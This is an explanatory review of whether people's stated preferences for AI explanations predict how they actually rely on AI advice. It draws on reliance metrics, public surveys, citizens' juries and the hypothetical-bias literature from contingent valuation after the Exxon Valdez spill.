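# Do stated preferences for AI explanations predict how people actually rely on AI?

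## What it means to want an explanation and to rely on AI

Explainable AI is the branch of computer science that tries to give people reasons for what AI systems produce, such as why a program rated a loan applicant as risky or marked a scan as suspicious. In surveys, people commonly say that explanations are important to them. But when they are working with an AI recommendation and can open an explanation with one click, they often decide without opening it.

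"Wanting an explanation" and "relying on AI" each cover several different things, and researchers measure them in ways that can disagree even for the same person on the same day. So we can't yet conclude that the survey answers were meaningless, or that the people who skipped the explanation were careless.

### What people say and what they choose

A stated preference is what a person says they want or would choose, in a survey, an interview or a hypothetical choice. For example, people state a preference when they tick "very important" next to "AI systems should explain their answers" or say they would pay an extra five dollars a month for a chatbot that shows its reasoning.

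A revealed preference is what a person's choices suggest they want when choosing means giving up something, such as money or time. Reading an explanation takes perhaps a minute, so a person who reads one in the middle of a working day gives some evidence that they value it. Economists use the term "hypothetical bias" for the gap between what people say they would pay or do and what they do when the choice is real.

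Choices need interpreting too. A person who doesn't open an explanation may not care for explanations, may have had no doubt about this particular answer, or may never have noticed the button.

Researchers' labels can obscure whether a measure records what people say or what they do. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026), which compares a chatbot and a dashboard as aids for industrial tasks, reports "intended reliance". This is participants' stated willingness to rely on the system in later tasks, so it belongs with the survey answers.

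### Explanations, accurate or not

An explanation, broadly defined, is any account given to a user of why an AI system produced an output, whether or not the account is accurate. For example, in *Not All Trust is the Same*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2026) asked about 300 people to judge whether university students would graduate or drop out, with the help of what looked like an AI system. The researchers had fixed its predictions in advance, and a simple rule-based program highlighted in green or red the three facts about each student that best fitted the prediction. Participants saw plausible explanations, but there was no model for the explanations to describe.

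Language models have added another kind of explanation, the reasoning trace, which is the text a model writes before its final answer. Users may see the trace in full or as a summary. For example, a chatbot asked which of two phone contracts is cheaper might write out the monthly fees, add the connection charges and compare the totals in its trace, then name the cheaper contract in its answer.

### Trust and reliance

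*Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See that later work on AI advice still cites, distinguishes trust from reliance, which are nearly the same in everyday speech: "trust is an attitude and reliance is a behavior". Lee and See define trust as the attitude that a person or machine will help one reach one's goals when the outcome is uncertain and one stands to lose something. They borrow a model from social psychology in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. An operator may therefore trust an automated controller and intend to use it, but not have time to switch it on.

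Researchers usually measure trust with a questionnaire and reliance by watching whether a person follows the system's advice. In *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2023) argue that trust is neither necessary nor sufficient for reliance, because time pressure, perceived risk and self-confidence also affect what people do. A tired clerk, for example, may follow a program she distrusts. In the student experiment, reported trust and reliance were only weakly related.

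Appropriate reliance means following advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Overreliance is following wrong advice, and underreliance is rejecting correct advice. Lee and See give an example of each failure. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty did not step in when its navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers that could have helped them.

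*In Search of Verifiability* (2023) gives this definition of appropriate reliance as a common one, and remarks that the literature has not defined the term well. One difficulty is that the definition judges decisions in hindsight. If an AI system is right nine times in ten and a user cannot tell which case it will get wrong, the sensible policy is to follow it every time, yet the definition counts one of those ten decisions as overreliance. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, make the related objection that the usual definition mixes up a person's estimate of how good the AI is in general with the person's judgement of the case at hand. It also treats a near toss-up and an obvious blunder as the same error. The definition is still used because it is easy to apply, and it does describe the ideal result, but it is a poor guide to whether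 somebody behaved reasonably.

### Four questions in the word "predict"

Whether stated preferences predict behaviour is really four questions, and each can have its own answer:

1. **Opening.** Does a person's stated wish for explanations predict that the person opens them?
2. **Reliance.** Does opening an explanation change which advice the person follows?
3. **Decision quality.** Does liking an explanation predict better decisions?
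4. **Adoption.** Does demand for explanations across a population predict which systems people and organisations take up?

A nurse might ask for explanations and open every one, yet follow the same advice she would have followed without them. Her stated preference would then predict only that she opens explanations, not which advice she follows. A hospital might choose a system for its price even though most of its staff asked for a more explainable one. The staff's preferences would then predict little about which system the hospital adopts, but would still predict how each of them uses it.

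The questions also call for different evidence. To study whether people open explanations, a researcher needs records of clicks or reading time and survey answers from the same people. Reliance is harder to study because people who choose to open an explanation may already doubt the advice, so comparing them with people who don't open it mixes the effect of doubt with the effect of reading. An experiment can avoid this by showing the explanation to a randomly chosen half of the participants, as Spillner and colleagues did. Such an experiment measures the effect of seeing an explanation, but it does not show who would have asked for one. Studying decision quality requires ratings of explanations and tasks with known answers, and studying adoption requires data on purchases or use.

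### How researchers count reliance

The simplest measure of reliance is the agreement rate, the share of all decisions that match the AI's advice. It can overstate reliance, because someone who would have marked a student as a likely dropout anyway agrees with the AI without relying on it.

The switch rate leaves out such cases by counting only initial disagreements. The person decides alone, sees the AI's advice, and decides again, and the researcher measures how often the person switches to the AI's answer. Guo and colleagues define reliance itself this way, as the probability that a decision-maker chooses the AI's recommendation when it differs from their own. The switch rate can suggest much less reliance than the share of final decisions that match the AI's advice. In the experiment of Spillner and colleagues, final decisions matched the advice about 73% of the time, but participants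 who had recorded a first answer switched in only about 35% of disagreements.

However, asking people for a first answer may itself change their behaviour. Spillner and colleagues assigned some participants to decide before seeing the advice and others to see it immediately. Those who decided first accepted wrong advice more often. The researchers had expected the opposite, because deciding first had reduced overreliance in an earlier experiment. Schoeffer and colleagues add that people may cling to their first guess, and that in many real decisions people don't make one before seeing advice.

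A control group can avoid this problem. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) infers acceptance by comparing people who saw the advice with people who judged the same cases unaided. Suppose that 40 of 100 unaided people disagree with the AI on a case, but only 30 of 100 advised people do. Forty could have switched to the AI's answer and ten apparently did, so the acceptance rate is a quarter. The method doesn't disturb people's thinking, but it can't show which individuals changed their minds.

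Neither the agreement rate nor the switch rate reflects whether the advice was correct. Raees and Papangelis (2026) make this criticism in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* after reviewing 22 studies, eight of which reported agreement rates and eight switch rates. Counting the acceptance of right and wrong advice separately solves this problem. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) sorts disagreements into four outcomes. For example, when using a screening tool for dengue fever, a clinician who has wrongly ruled out the disease can switch to the tool's correct answer or keep the wrong one, while a clinician who has rightly ruled it out can reject the tool's false alarm or accept it.

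Researchers turn these outcomes into two rates, for which *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) gives the formulas:

- Relative AI reliance = switches to right advice ÷ all disagreements in which the AI was right and the person wrong.
- Relative self-reliance = refusals of wrong advice ÷ all disagreements in which the person was right and the AI wrong.

Someone who follows advice only when it is right scores 1 on both measures. Someone who always follows it scores 1 on the first and 0 on the second, and someone who never follows it scores the reverse.

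Researchers define "overreliance" differently. Some use the term only when a clinician was right at first but gave in to the AI's false alarm. Others also count a clinician who would have made the same mistake alone. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* lists another definition, in which reliance is excessive whenever people accept advice more often than the system is right. Two experiments can therefore report opposite findings on overreliance even when participants behave similarly.

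### When more reliance means better decisions

Suppose an explanation makes people more willing to accept AI advice, whether it is right or wrong. Acceptance of right advice rises from 70% to 80%, and acceptance of wrong advice rises from 40% to 50%. There are only two possible answers, so anyone who rejects the advice gives the other answer.

If the AI is right in 80 of 100 cases, people without the explanation accept 56 of the 80 right recommendations and reject 12 of the 20 wrong ones, for a total of 68 correct decisions. With the explanation they accept 64 and reject 10, for a total of 74. If the AI is right in only 50 cases, the same rates give 65 correct decisions both without the explanation (35 plus 30) and with it (40 plus 25). If the AI is right in fewer than half the cases, people make fewer correct decisions with the explanation than without it.

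| AI is right in | Advice followed, without → with explanation | Correct decisions, without → with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 80 of 100 cases | 64 → 74 | 68 → 74 |
| 50 of 100 cases | 55 → 65 | 65 → 65 |
| 30 of 100 cases | 49 → 59 | 63 → 59 |

Reliance rises by ten points in every row, while decisions get better, stay the same or get worse. A rise in reliance is therefore little evidence, by itself, that decisions have improved. The explanation also didn't make anyone in this example a better judge of advice, because the gap between the acceptance of right and wrong advice is thirty points with or without it. Decisions improve in the top row only because people defer more often to a system that is usually right. If they had deferred every time, they would have made 80 correct decisions.

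The level of reliance does not determine how accurate a person's decisions are, even when it matches the AI's accuracy. Schoeffer and colleagues give the example of an AI that is right in seven of ten cases and a person who follows it in seven of ten. If the person follows exactly the seven correct recommendations, all ten decisions are correct. If the person follows all three wrong recommendations and four of the correct ones, only four decisions are correct.

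Guo and colleagues quantify this distinction. They calculate the score of an ideal decision-maker who uses both the person's own judgement and the AI's recommendation, then recalculate it with that decision-maker required to follow the AI exactly as often as the real participants did. The drop in score is the loss from following the AI too often or too seldom. The remaining gap between the restricted ideal and the participants' actual score is the loss from following it in the wrong cases. An explanation that helped people spot errors would reduce the second loss.

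A recent experiment had results similar to those in the top row of the table. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) asked 240 people whether the asking prices of used cars were reasonable or too high. Participants received advice from GPT-5.1, an OpenAI language model, and the researchers picked the cars so that the advice was right in exactly 75% of cases, as judged by three car experts. Half of the participants also saw written explanations. Those who did accepted right advice in 74.6% of cases, compared with 69.9% for those who didn't. They rejected wrong advice in 37.7% of cases, compared with 40.0%, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

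The explanations raised the share of correct decisions by about three points, to roughly 65%, but the experiment found no sign that participants had become better at telling right advice from wrong. Accuracy alone would not show this. A participant who accepted every recommendation could have expected to be right 75% of the time. If the AI had been right half the time and acceptance rates had stayed the same, the gain would have shrunk to about one point.

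All of these calculations need a correct answer to score against. A used car has a correct price if experts agree on one, and a student either graduates or doesn't, but much of what people ask chatbots has no such answer. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), which studies how people choose among AI advisors, points out that personal and moral advice may have no single correct answer. A researcher can count how many people take a chatbot's advice to leave a job and ask them later whether they regret it, but cannot score each decision as right or wrong at the time.

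## What surveys and citizens' juries say about explainable AI

When researchers ask only about explanations, most people say that explanations matter. When people must choose between explanations and accuracy, studies disagree about which they prefer. Much of the disagreement comes from how researchers ask the question.

### Rating explanations on their own

The fullest evidence comes from *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence* (Nussberger, Luo and colleagues, 2022), which reports seven studies with 2,475 members of the public in the United States and Britain.

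In the first study, 170 Americans each read about twenty real uses of AI, ranging from medical treatment to news reporting and photo albums. The researchers defined an explainable AI as one whose decisions people can explain in non-technical terms. Participants rated, from 1 to 5, how important it was that each AI "is explainable, even if it performs accurately". The median rating was 4, where 3 meant "moderately important". The median was 5 for reviewing parole, 3 for reporting political news and 2 for organising pictures. It made no detectable difference whether the AI decided by itself or only advised a person.

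Two follow-up studies used samples that matched the American and British populations in age, sex and ethnicity. The researchers replaced the word "explainable" with "understandable", in case the first result depended on the term. The mean rating was 3.70 among 258 Americans and 3.68 among 246 Britons. In both countries, people rated high-stakes uses about 1.5 points above low-stakes ones. They also gave about 0.6 points more to uses that allocate something scarce, such as jobs or loans.

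Most of the uses that involved scarcity also involved high stakes, so a further study separated the two. Its 84 participants read four versions of each of five cases. In one case an AI allocated flu vaccines, and the researchers varied how dangerous the flu was and how much vaccine was available. Higher stakes raised the rating by 0.85 points and scarcity by 0.49.

People didn't have to give anything up for an explanation in any of these ratings, because the phrase "even if it performs accurately" let them take accuracy for granted. A mean of 3.7 shows that people would like explanations, but not how much they would sacrifice for them.

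The ratings also barely depended on how accurate the AI was. When 261 Americans rated the importance of explanations for separate systems that were right 60%, 70%, 80% or 90% of the time, their ratings fell slightly as accuracy rose, but the mean stayed above 3.7 even at 90%. If people wanted explanations mainly to catch errors, the ratings should have fallen much more.

### When an explanation costs accuracy

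In their last two studies, Nussberger and colleagues told participants that more accurate AI systems are often less explainable. Participants then used a slider to indicate their preference between an AI that was "completely accurate" but "not at all explainable" and one that was "completely explainable" but "not at all accurate". Negative scores meant a preference for accuracy. The mean was −0.36 among 112 participants in the first of these studies and −0.32 among 1,344 in the second.

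Participants preferred accuracy over explainability more strongly when stakes were high or resources were scarce, even though they also considered explanations more important under those conditions. The two results are compatible because people plausibly care more about every feature of a system when a decision is serious, with accuracy gaining more importance than explainability. However, the effects of stakes and scarcity were tiny in the larger study, where each person saw only one combination of the two.

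The overall preference for accuracy was also modest. The reported test statistics imply that the average answer was only about a quarter of a standard deviation from the midpoint, so many answers probably favored explainability. And the slider doesn't measure how many percentage points of accuracy someone would give up for an explanation. One end of it described a system that no sensible person would use, even with good explanations.

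Nussberger and colleagues also note that defining accuracy as making fewer "mistakes" may have made it sound more attractive. A later study makes this somewhat less likely. In *Investigating choices regarding the accuracy-transparency trade-off of AI-based systems across contexts*, Hunsicker, König and Langer (2025) asked 468 people to choose a system as if they were responsible for introducing it in an organisation. Some participants read about accuracy rates and others about error rates, but the wording didn't affect which system they chose. Telling participants that they would have to justify a decision also made no difference. They did favour accuracy more in medicine than in hiring, finance or law.

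### Two citizens' juries

A citizens' jury brings together a small cross-section of the public for several days to hear expert witnesses, discuss a policy question and vote on it. In *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making*, van der Veer, Riste and colleagues (2021) studied two such juries, which met in Manchester and Coventry in February 2019. Each had 18 jurors, who met for five days and received £500 each plus expenses.

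The jurors considered four scenarios: diagnosing strokes, matching donor kidneys to patients, recruiting staff, and a criminal justice case that turned on predicting who would reoffend. In each scenario they chose between the same three kinds of system. System A followed explicit rules and could explain its decisions fully, but was less accurate than a human expert. System B matched the expert and could explain itself in part. System C, a deep learning system, beat the expert and offered no explanation. The votes of the two juries together were:

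| Scenario | A: least accurate, full explanation | B: expert accuracy, partial explanation | C: most accurate, no explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stroke diagnosis | 0 | 5 | 31 |
| Kidney matching | 1 | 2 | 33 |
| Recruitment | 7 | 20 | 9 |
| Criminal justice | 15 | 13 | 8 |

The jurors' reasons for this pattern had more to do with what a person could do with an explanation than with the stakes. A rejected job applicant could use one to improve, and an offender could learn what to work on. A patient matched with a kidney mostly needed the transplant. One juror compared being matched to winning the lottery, where "you just need to know that you won". Jurors also doubted that recruitment decisions had one right answer, and they worried more about biased data outside medicine than within it. The stakes alone can't explain the pattern, because a criminal justice decision can be as serious as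 a medical one.

In the kidney scenario, 13 of the 36 jurors said it was very or fairly important for a patient to receive an explanation, but only three voted for a system that would give any. At least ten jurors therefore rated explanations as important but voted to do without them.

The contrast between medicine and the other fields is tentative, partly because the witnesses differed. The medical witnesses included a patient waiting for a kidney, who may have made the harm of a poor match vivid to jurors. The witnesses on recruitment and criminal justice were people who would use the systems, such as recruitment agency staff, rather than people the systems would be used to assess. The juries also disagreed about recruitment. In Coventry, 14 of 18 jurors chose system B, while the Manchester jurors split evenly between the three systems.

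### British surveys that put explanations first

Much larger surveys appear to contradict the juries' medical votes. For the Ada Lovelace Institute and The Alan Turing Institute's *How do people feel about AI?* (2023), two British research institutes surveyed 4,010 adults in November and December 2022. They told respondents that AI systems often aim to be faster and more accurate than people, but that it may not always be possible to explain a decision. They then asked which of four statements best reflected the respondent's own opinion. In slightly shortened form, the statements and the share choosing each were:

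- The most accurate decision matters more than an explanation (10%).
- In some circumstances an explanation should be given, even if the decision is then less accurate (26%).
- An explanation should always be given, even if all decisions are then less accurate (22%).
- Humans, not computers, should always decide and be able to explain their decisions to the people affected (31%).

The institutes concluded that the British public values explainability over accuracy. Adults under 45 most often chose the second statement, while older people most often chose the fourth.

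The second wave, the Ada Lovelace Institute's *How do people feel about AI?* (2025), repeated the question with 3,513 people in late 2024. Only 8% put accuracy first. The headline figure was the 62% who thought decisions should always come with an explanation, but that includes 37% of respondents who wanted humans to decide. The remaining 25% or so wanted AI systems to explain every decision at the expense of accuracy, close to the 22% two years earlier.

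These answers conflict with the juries less than the headlines suggest. A juror who voted for the unexplained system in the stroke scenario and the fully explained one in the criminal justice scenario would sensibly choose "in some circumstances" from the survey's four statements. The institutes would then count that answer as support for explanations over accuracy. The survey question covered AI decisions in general, so respondents couldn't give one answer for hospitals and another for courts.

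The institutes' 2023 publication also cites the two juries as finding that people prioritise explainability over accuracy. The jurors leaned that way on criminal justice, but in the medical scenarios 64 of 72 votes went to the system that offered no explanation.

The simpler version has reached policymakers. Parker (2025), an associate director of the Ada Lovelace Institute, says in *License to build*, an article for a government audience, that the public values "human explainability above increased accuracy". The word "human" matters because the most popular answer in both waves was that a person should make the decision.

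### How the range of options changes the ranking

In a choice experiment, people choose between options that differ in several features, and researchers use the choices to estimate how much each feature matters to them. Ploug, Sundby and colleagues, in *Population Preferences for Performance and Explainability of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (2021), used this method with 1,027 Danish adults. Each respondent made twelve choices between three imaginary hospital AI systems, and could reject all three.

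Whether a physician kept final responsibility mattered most, with 46.8% of the total weight. Explanation came second with 27.3%, followed by tests for discrimination with 14.8% and the system's performance with only 6.6%. Danish patients therefore seem to care four times as much about explanations as about accuracy, while almost all British jurors seem willing to give up explanations for better diagnosis.

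But a feature's weight depends on the gap between the best and worst versions that people see. If researchers showed flat-hunters only rents between £1,000 and £1,020 a month, rent would seem hardly to matter. In the Danish experiment, the worst system was as good as a physician and the best was "significantly better", so respondents were never asked whether they would accept worse care than a doctor's in return for an explanation. Ploug and colleagues acknowledge that including less accurate systems would probably have changed the weight of performance. They left such systems out because they thought hospitals were unlikely to adopt them.

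A hiring experiment that varied performance more widely found the reverse order, with performance ranking above explanation. In *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026) asked 1,919 American job seekers to make eight choices between pairs of systems that might judge their applications. The systems wrongly rejected 10%, 20% or 30% of qualified applicants. Cutting that share from 30% to 10% made people 28.5 percentage points more likely to choose a system, while adding a "meaningful explanation" made them 12.8 points more likely.

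The range of performance is the most obvious cause of this reversal, though the countries and the descriptions of the systems also differed. The move from hospitals to hiring probably doesn't explain it. The jurors and Hunsicker and colleagues' participants favoured accuracy more in medicine than in hiring, so a change of setting alone should have had the opposite effect.

Wang and colleagues found that job seekers valued an explanation about as much when the system rarely erred as when it often did. This agrees with the ratings of systems that were right between 60% and 90% of the time. Applicants may want reasons partly as a matter of respect, whether or not the reasons help correct a mistake. The experiment can't confirm that motive because it did not measure why people chose as they did.

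### What people were asking for

"Explainable" meant different things in each study. For the British jurors, a full explanation let someone trace a system's reasoning from start to finish, while a partial one showed which facts mattered but not how. The Danish respondents compared AI systems with a physician whose decisions were either easier to explain than the AI's or just as hard. They saw most of the benefit in the AI matching the physician, which suggests that they wanted to keep the level of explanation they already had. The American job seekers read only the words "meaningful explanation" and had to work out for themselves what that would involve.

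Some people also find explainability hard to grasp. In the study that varied stakes and scarcity, Nussberger and colleagues recruited 120 people and excluded 36 who twice failed questions about the definition of explainability and the task. A poll without such checks presumably includes many answers from people who understand the term differently.

People who want an explanation may still disagree about which kind. In *Understanding Consumer Preferences for Explanations Generated by XAI Algorithms*, Ramon, Vermeire and colleagues (2021) ran choice experiments on explanations of targeted advertisements and loan decisions. They found that people generally disliked counterfactual explanations, which describe what would have changed the decision, such as "you would have received the loan if your income had been higher". But people found them more acceptable after a refusal, when applicants can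 learn from them how they could have succeeded.

Keswani, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, asked about a more demanding property, whether an AI reasons as a thoughtful person would. They described three systems to 150 Americans. The first could not accurately explain how it reached its decisions. The second could, but it reasoned in ways that could feel foreign. The third explained its decisions accurately and reasoned like a well-informed human. Asked whether they could imagine any scenario in which they would prefer the third, 86.6% said yes.

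It is very easy to answer yes to that question, and participants were told to assume that all three systems were equally accurate. When Keswani and colleagues asked about sixteen specific uses, a statistically significant majority chose the human-like system for only five, including military targeting, bail and advice on moral dilemmas. Most participants also rated accuracy as essential for autonomous vehicles and kidney allocation. The survey suggests that many people want human-like reasoning in some grave decisions, other things being equal. It doesn't show that they would accept more errors to get it, although Keswani and colleagues use the results to argue for new alignment research.

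Wanting an explanation from AI is also different from wanting to know that AI is involved. Pew Research Center's *Americans want transparency when AI is used in their healthcare* (2026) reports a June 2026 survey of 3,488 adults, 72% of whom thought it extremely or very important for healthcare providers to tell them when AI is used. The share who wanted to know was 81% for analysing scans or making a diagnosis and 56% for scheduling appointments. A hospital could satisfy these people with a one-line notice, without explaining any of the AI's outputs. The poll is therefore good evidence of demand for disclosure, but its 72% should not be counted as support for explainable AI.

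### A person who decides and explains

Many people seem to want a human involved more than they want an explanation from a machine. In the Danish experiment, physician responsibility outweighed every other feature. Having a human make the decision made American job seekers 27.2 percentage points more likely to choose a system, more than twice the effect of an explanation. In both waves of the British survey, more people chose the statement about human decisions than any other.

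In the fourth British statement, a human both makes the decision and explains it. People who mainly object to automated decisions would choose it, and so would people who mainly want reasons and trust humans to give better ones. The choice experiments vary these two features separately, and in them a human decision-maker matters more to respondents than an explanation. A company that built explainable software in response to the British figures could therefore disappoint a third of the public.

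Similarly, jurors in the kidney scenario were content for an AI system to match patients without giving reasons, but they still expected a doctor to deliver the decision and answer questions about it.

### Time to think

The jurors heard witnesses and argued for five days, while the British survey of 2022 took about 20 minutes and covered nine uses of AI. People may come to prefer accuracy once they have thought about the matter, and there is a little evidence for this. The organisers selected jurors partly to match the national range of views on automation, and 23 of the 36 began with some discomfort about letting automated systems make more decisions without human intervention. Large majorities of the jurors later chose the unexplained medical systems.

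However, the question the jurors answered before the jury was about automation, and nobody asked them then to choose between the three systems, so there is no way to tell how many changed their minds. Participants in the online experiment by Hunsicker and colleagues also leaned towards accuracy in medicine. They did not deliberate, so people can evidently arrive at that preference without five days of discussion, though discussion may strengthen it.

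### Attitudes towards systems that nobody had to use

All of this evidence consists of stated preferences. Nussberger and colleagues say they studied attitudes instead of revealed choices because people were debating interpretable AI before organisations had widely deployed systems that differed in how interpretable they were. There were few real choices to observe, and policymakers needed some guide to public opinion in the meantime.

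That argument was reasonable in 2022, but it has weakened as people have started to use AI themselves. By late 2024, 40% of the British public had used a large language model such as ChatGPT, according to the Ada Lovelace Institute.

Survey respondents can disapprove of a system without intending to avoid it. Wang and colleagues asked job seekers to rate the legitimacy of AI hiring and their intention to apply to employers that use it. On five-point scales, legitimacy averaged 2.85 and intention to apply 3.24. About 8% of the sample doubted that AI hiring was legitimate but still intended to apply. The job seekers' choices between systems were also hypothetical, and getting an explanation involved no delay or effort.

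Nussberger and colleagues describe a more revealing choice. A healthcare provider might offer patients one diagnostic system that vastly outperforms doctors but can't be interpreted, and another that can be interpreted but is only slightly better than doctors. The choice would affect the accuracy of patients' own diagnoses as well as the explanations they receive.

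## The Exxon Valdez oil spill and the trouble with hypothetical payments

Economists were arguing about hypothetical choices long before anyone polled the public about AI. Much of the debate is about contingent valuation, a survey method in which people say what they would pay for something nobody sells, such as a cleaner river. The value is "contingent" because it depends on the situation described in the survey. Courts and governments use these answers, so researchers have worked hard to find out how far they can be trusted.

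### Putting a price on Prince William Sound

On 24 March 1989, the tanker Exxon Valdez hit submerged rocks off Alaska and spilled 11 million gallons of crude oil into Prince William Sound. Some of the losses were fairly easy to price, and one later estimate valued the lost recreation days at about $4 million. But many Americans who would never visit the Sound also minded the damage. They had lost what economists call "passive use value", the value people place on something without using it. This value almost never shows in people's behaviour, because those who never planned to visit Alaska had no trips to cancel.

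In the same year, a federal appeals court ruled in *Ohio v. Department of the Interior* that polluters could owe compensation for lost passive use value as long as someone could measure it reliably. Billions of dollars in compensation could therefore depend on a survey.

In *Contingent Valuation and Lost Passive Use*, Carson, Mitchell and colleagues (2003) describe a survey they conducted for the state of Alaska as it prepared to sue Exxon. They spent 18 months developing it. Interviewers then spoke to 1,043 people across the United States for about 40 minutes each, and spent nearly half of that time explaining the spill and a plan to prevent another. Under the plan, two Coast Guard ships would escort each tanker through Prince William Sound for the next ten years, and households would help pay for this through a one-time federal tax. Interviewers also read out reasons for voting against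 the plan, such as having more important uses for the money.

The interviewers then asked people how they would vote if the plan cost their household a randomly assigned amount. Support fell from 67% at $10 to 52% at $30, 51% at $60 and 34% at $120. The interviewers followed up with a higher price for people who voted for the plan and a lower price for everyone else. The two answers placed each household's willingness to pay within a range, such as $30 to $60, and the researchers estimated the median at about $30. They multiplied this by the number of English-speaking households, about 91 million, to get a national total of $2.8 billion.

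The same votes can support much larger totals:

| Amount per household | National total |
|---|---|
| $30, the median | $2.8 billion |
| $54, the lowest mean that fits the votes | $4.9 billion |
| $79, the mean from a fitted curve | $7.2 billion |

The lowest estimate of the mean, $54, assumes that each household would pay only the minimum of its range. Even then, $22 of it comes from the 9% of households in the top range, above $250. The mean therefore depends heavily on a few people who agreed to high prices. The median would be the same if they had agreed to no more than $100. Carson and colleagues used the median because they wanted a cautious figure.

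No court ruled on the estimate. Exxon settled for $1 billion in damages, on top of the more than $2 billion it spent cleaning up and restoring the area.

### Do the answers express value or approval?

Exxon paid for its own research into whether contingent valuation worked. In *Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation*, Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues (1992) asked shoppers at two malls near Atlanta about covering waste-oil ponds to save birds that die after landing in them. Each shopper read that the covers would save either 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds a year, and wrote down the most they would pay.

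The mean answers were $80, $78 and $88, and the differences were too small to distinguish from chance. The median was $25 in all three groups. Economists use the term "insensitivity to scope" when people offer about the same amount regardless of how much they would get for it. If the researchers had asked only about 2,000 birds, the answers would have looked like a sensible valuation.

In a second experiment, Desvousges and colleagues asked people to name the most they would pay for better protection against oil spills, and 3% gave a figure of $1,000 or more. When they asked others whether they would pay $1,000, 34% said yes.

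The economists Peter Diamond and Jerry Hausman were among the critics who thought such answers worked like charitable donations. People give $20 to a good cause partly for the "warm glow" of having helped, without calculating how many birds it will save. On this view, a stated payment shows that someone approves of a programme, but not how much they value it. In *Contingent Valuation*, Diamond and Hausman (1994) traced the problem to "an absence of preferences, not a flaw in survey methodology". If they are right, better questionnaires can't help much, because people have no settled value to report.

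Carson (2012), in *Contingent Valuation*, replies that the bird questionnaires also described the three numbers of birds as "much less than 1%", "less than 1%" and "about 2%" of the population, which makes them sound similar. When another economist, Michael Hanemann, repeated the study in a shopping mall with 1% and 10% of the birds at risk, people offered significantly more to save the larger share. By 1997, Carson had found 30 comparisons in which people who were offered more of something would pay more for it. In two large surveys with in-person interviews, respondents valued the bigger programme almost twice as much as the smaller one.

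These results show that a survey can avoid insensitivity to scope, but researchers still need to vary the quantity in each survey to check whether it did.

Diamond and Hausman also wanted surveys to pass a stricter test, in which the values people give to two parts of a programme add up to the value they give to the whole. Carson answers that students fail this test even when they value coffee and pizza. That is a fair reply to the charge that only surveys produce irrational answers, but inconsistent answers are still just as hard to use in court.

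### The conditions set by the NOAA panel

The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), which had to write rules for assessing oil damage, asked a panel of experts to judge the method. The *Report of the NOAA Panel on Contingent Valuation* (Arrow, Solow and colleagues, 1993) set demanding conditions. Researchers should interview a random sample of the population, preferably face to face, and ask for a vote on a programme with a stated cost. They should remind respondents of other uses for the money and ask them afterwards why they voted that way. The panel would treat a survey as unreliable if the answers did not vary enough with the scale of the damage.

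The panel concluded that studies meeting these conditions could be "the starting point of a judicial process of damage assessment". It still expected people answering hypothetical questions to overstate what they would pay, and it doubted that this could be corrected automatically.

The dispute continued for decades. Hausman (2012), in *Contingent Valuation*, called the method "hopeless", and *From Hopeless to Curious* (2013) replied that dismissing it was unwarranted. Alaska funded one of the main studies and Exxon funded the other, so the panel's qualified approval is probably the best guide to what a very good survey can achieve.

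### How large hypothetical bias is

The most direct way to measure hypothetical bias is to ask one group of people whether they would pay for something and offer another group the chance to buy it. Arrow and colleagues describe one such experiment, on protecting water flow in two Montana rivers. More people offered money when the donation was hypothetical than when it was real. Among those who offered anything, however, the amounts were similar in both groups, so the exaggeration came mainly from people who said they would give but would not have given at all.

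Even simple comparisons can be hard to interpret. Three economists compared the quantity of strawberries people said they would buy with actual sales and found no significant difference. Diamond, Hausman and two colleagues reanalysed the data and concluded that the survey overestimated sales, sometimes by as much as 50%.

Meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies, give a better idea of the typical gap. In one from 2005, which Carson cites, Murphy and colleagues found that the median ratio of hypothetical to real payments was 1.35. In a typical study, people who said they would pay $13.50 would really pay $10. A few very large ratios made the mean higher. *Factors Explaining the Hypothetical Bias*, an analysis of 462 observations from 87 studies, criticises authors who remove such extreme results arbitrarily.

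*Understanding Hypothetical Bias* (Penn and Hu, 2018) reviewed more than 500 articles, including unpublished ones, and examined 131 studies. The studies compared people's answers to hypothetical questions with what they spent when researchers tried to make the spending real, for example in a classroom laid out like a shop where participants had money to spend. Overall, hypothetical spending was almost twice as high as real spending, according to TherapyToronto's *Study suggests people overestimate what they’re willing to pay when answering surveys*.

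The bias seems to be smaller when people say how much they would accept to give something up. *The Extent of Hypothetical Bias in Willingness to Accept* (Penn and Hu, 2021) reviewed studies of such questions and found little or no bias in most of them. In its own field experiment with containers of honey, the amounts people said they would accept did not differ significantly from the amounts they accepted in real transactions.

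### When surveys give lower values than behaviour

A 1996 review by Carson and three colleagues points the other way. It combined 616 comparisons from 83 studies that had valued the same thing by survey and by observing behaviour. For example, researchers can estimate the value of a fishing site from how far people travel to reach it, or the value of clean air from how much more houses cost where the air is cleaner. On average, the survey value was 0.89 times the value inferred from behaviour, and the median ratio was 0.75. The two kinds of estimate also tended to rise and fall together, with a correlation of 0.78.

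The experiments and the 1996 comparison measure "real value" differently, so their results conflict less directly than they might appear to. In the experiments, real value is usually the money people hand over. In the 1996 comparison, it is an estimate that depends on the researchers' assumptions, such as how much an hour of driving costs a fisherman. If those assumptions make the behavioural estimate too high, the survey values will look low by comparison.

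The goods also differ in how much experience people have valuing them. Visitors to a fishing site have already decided many times whether it is worth the journey and can draw on that when they answer a survey, whereas few people have ever had to decide what an uncovered oil pond is worth to them.

Real payments can also be a poor benchmark for public goods, which benefit everyone whether or not they pay. Someone may value a river at $50 but donate nothing in the hope that others will pay to protect it. If that person says in a survey that they would donate $50, the answer is higher than their actual donation but matches the value they place on the river.

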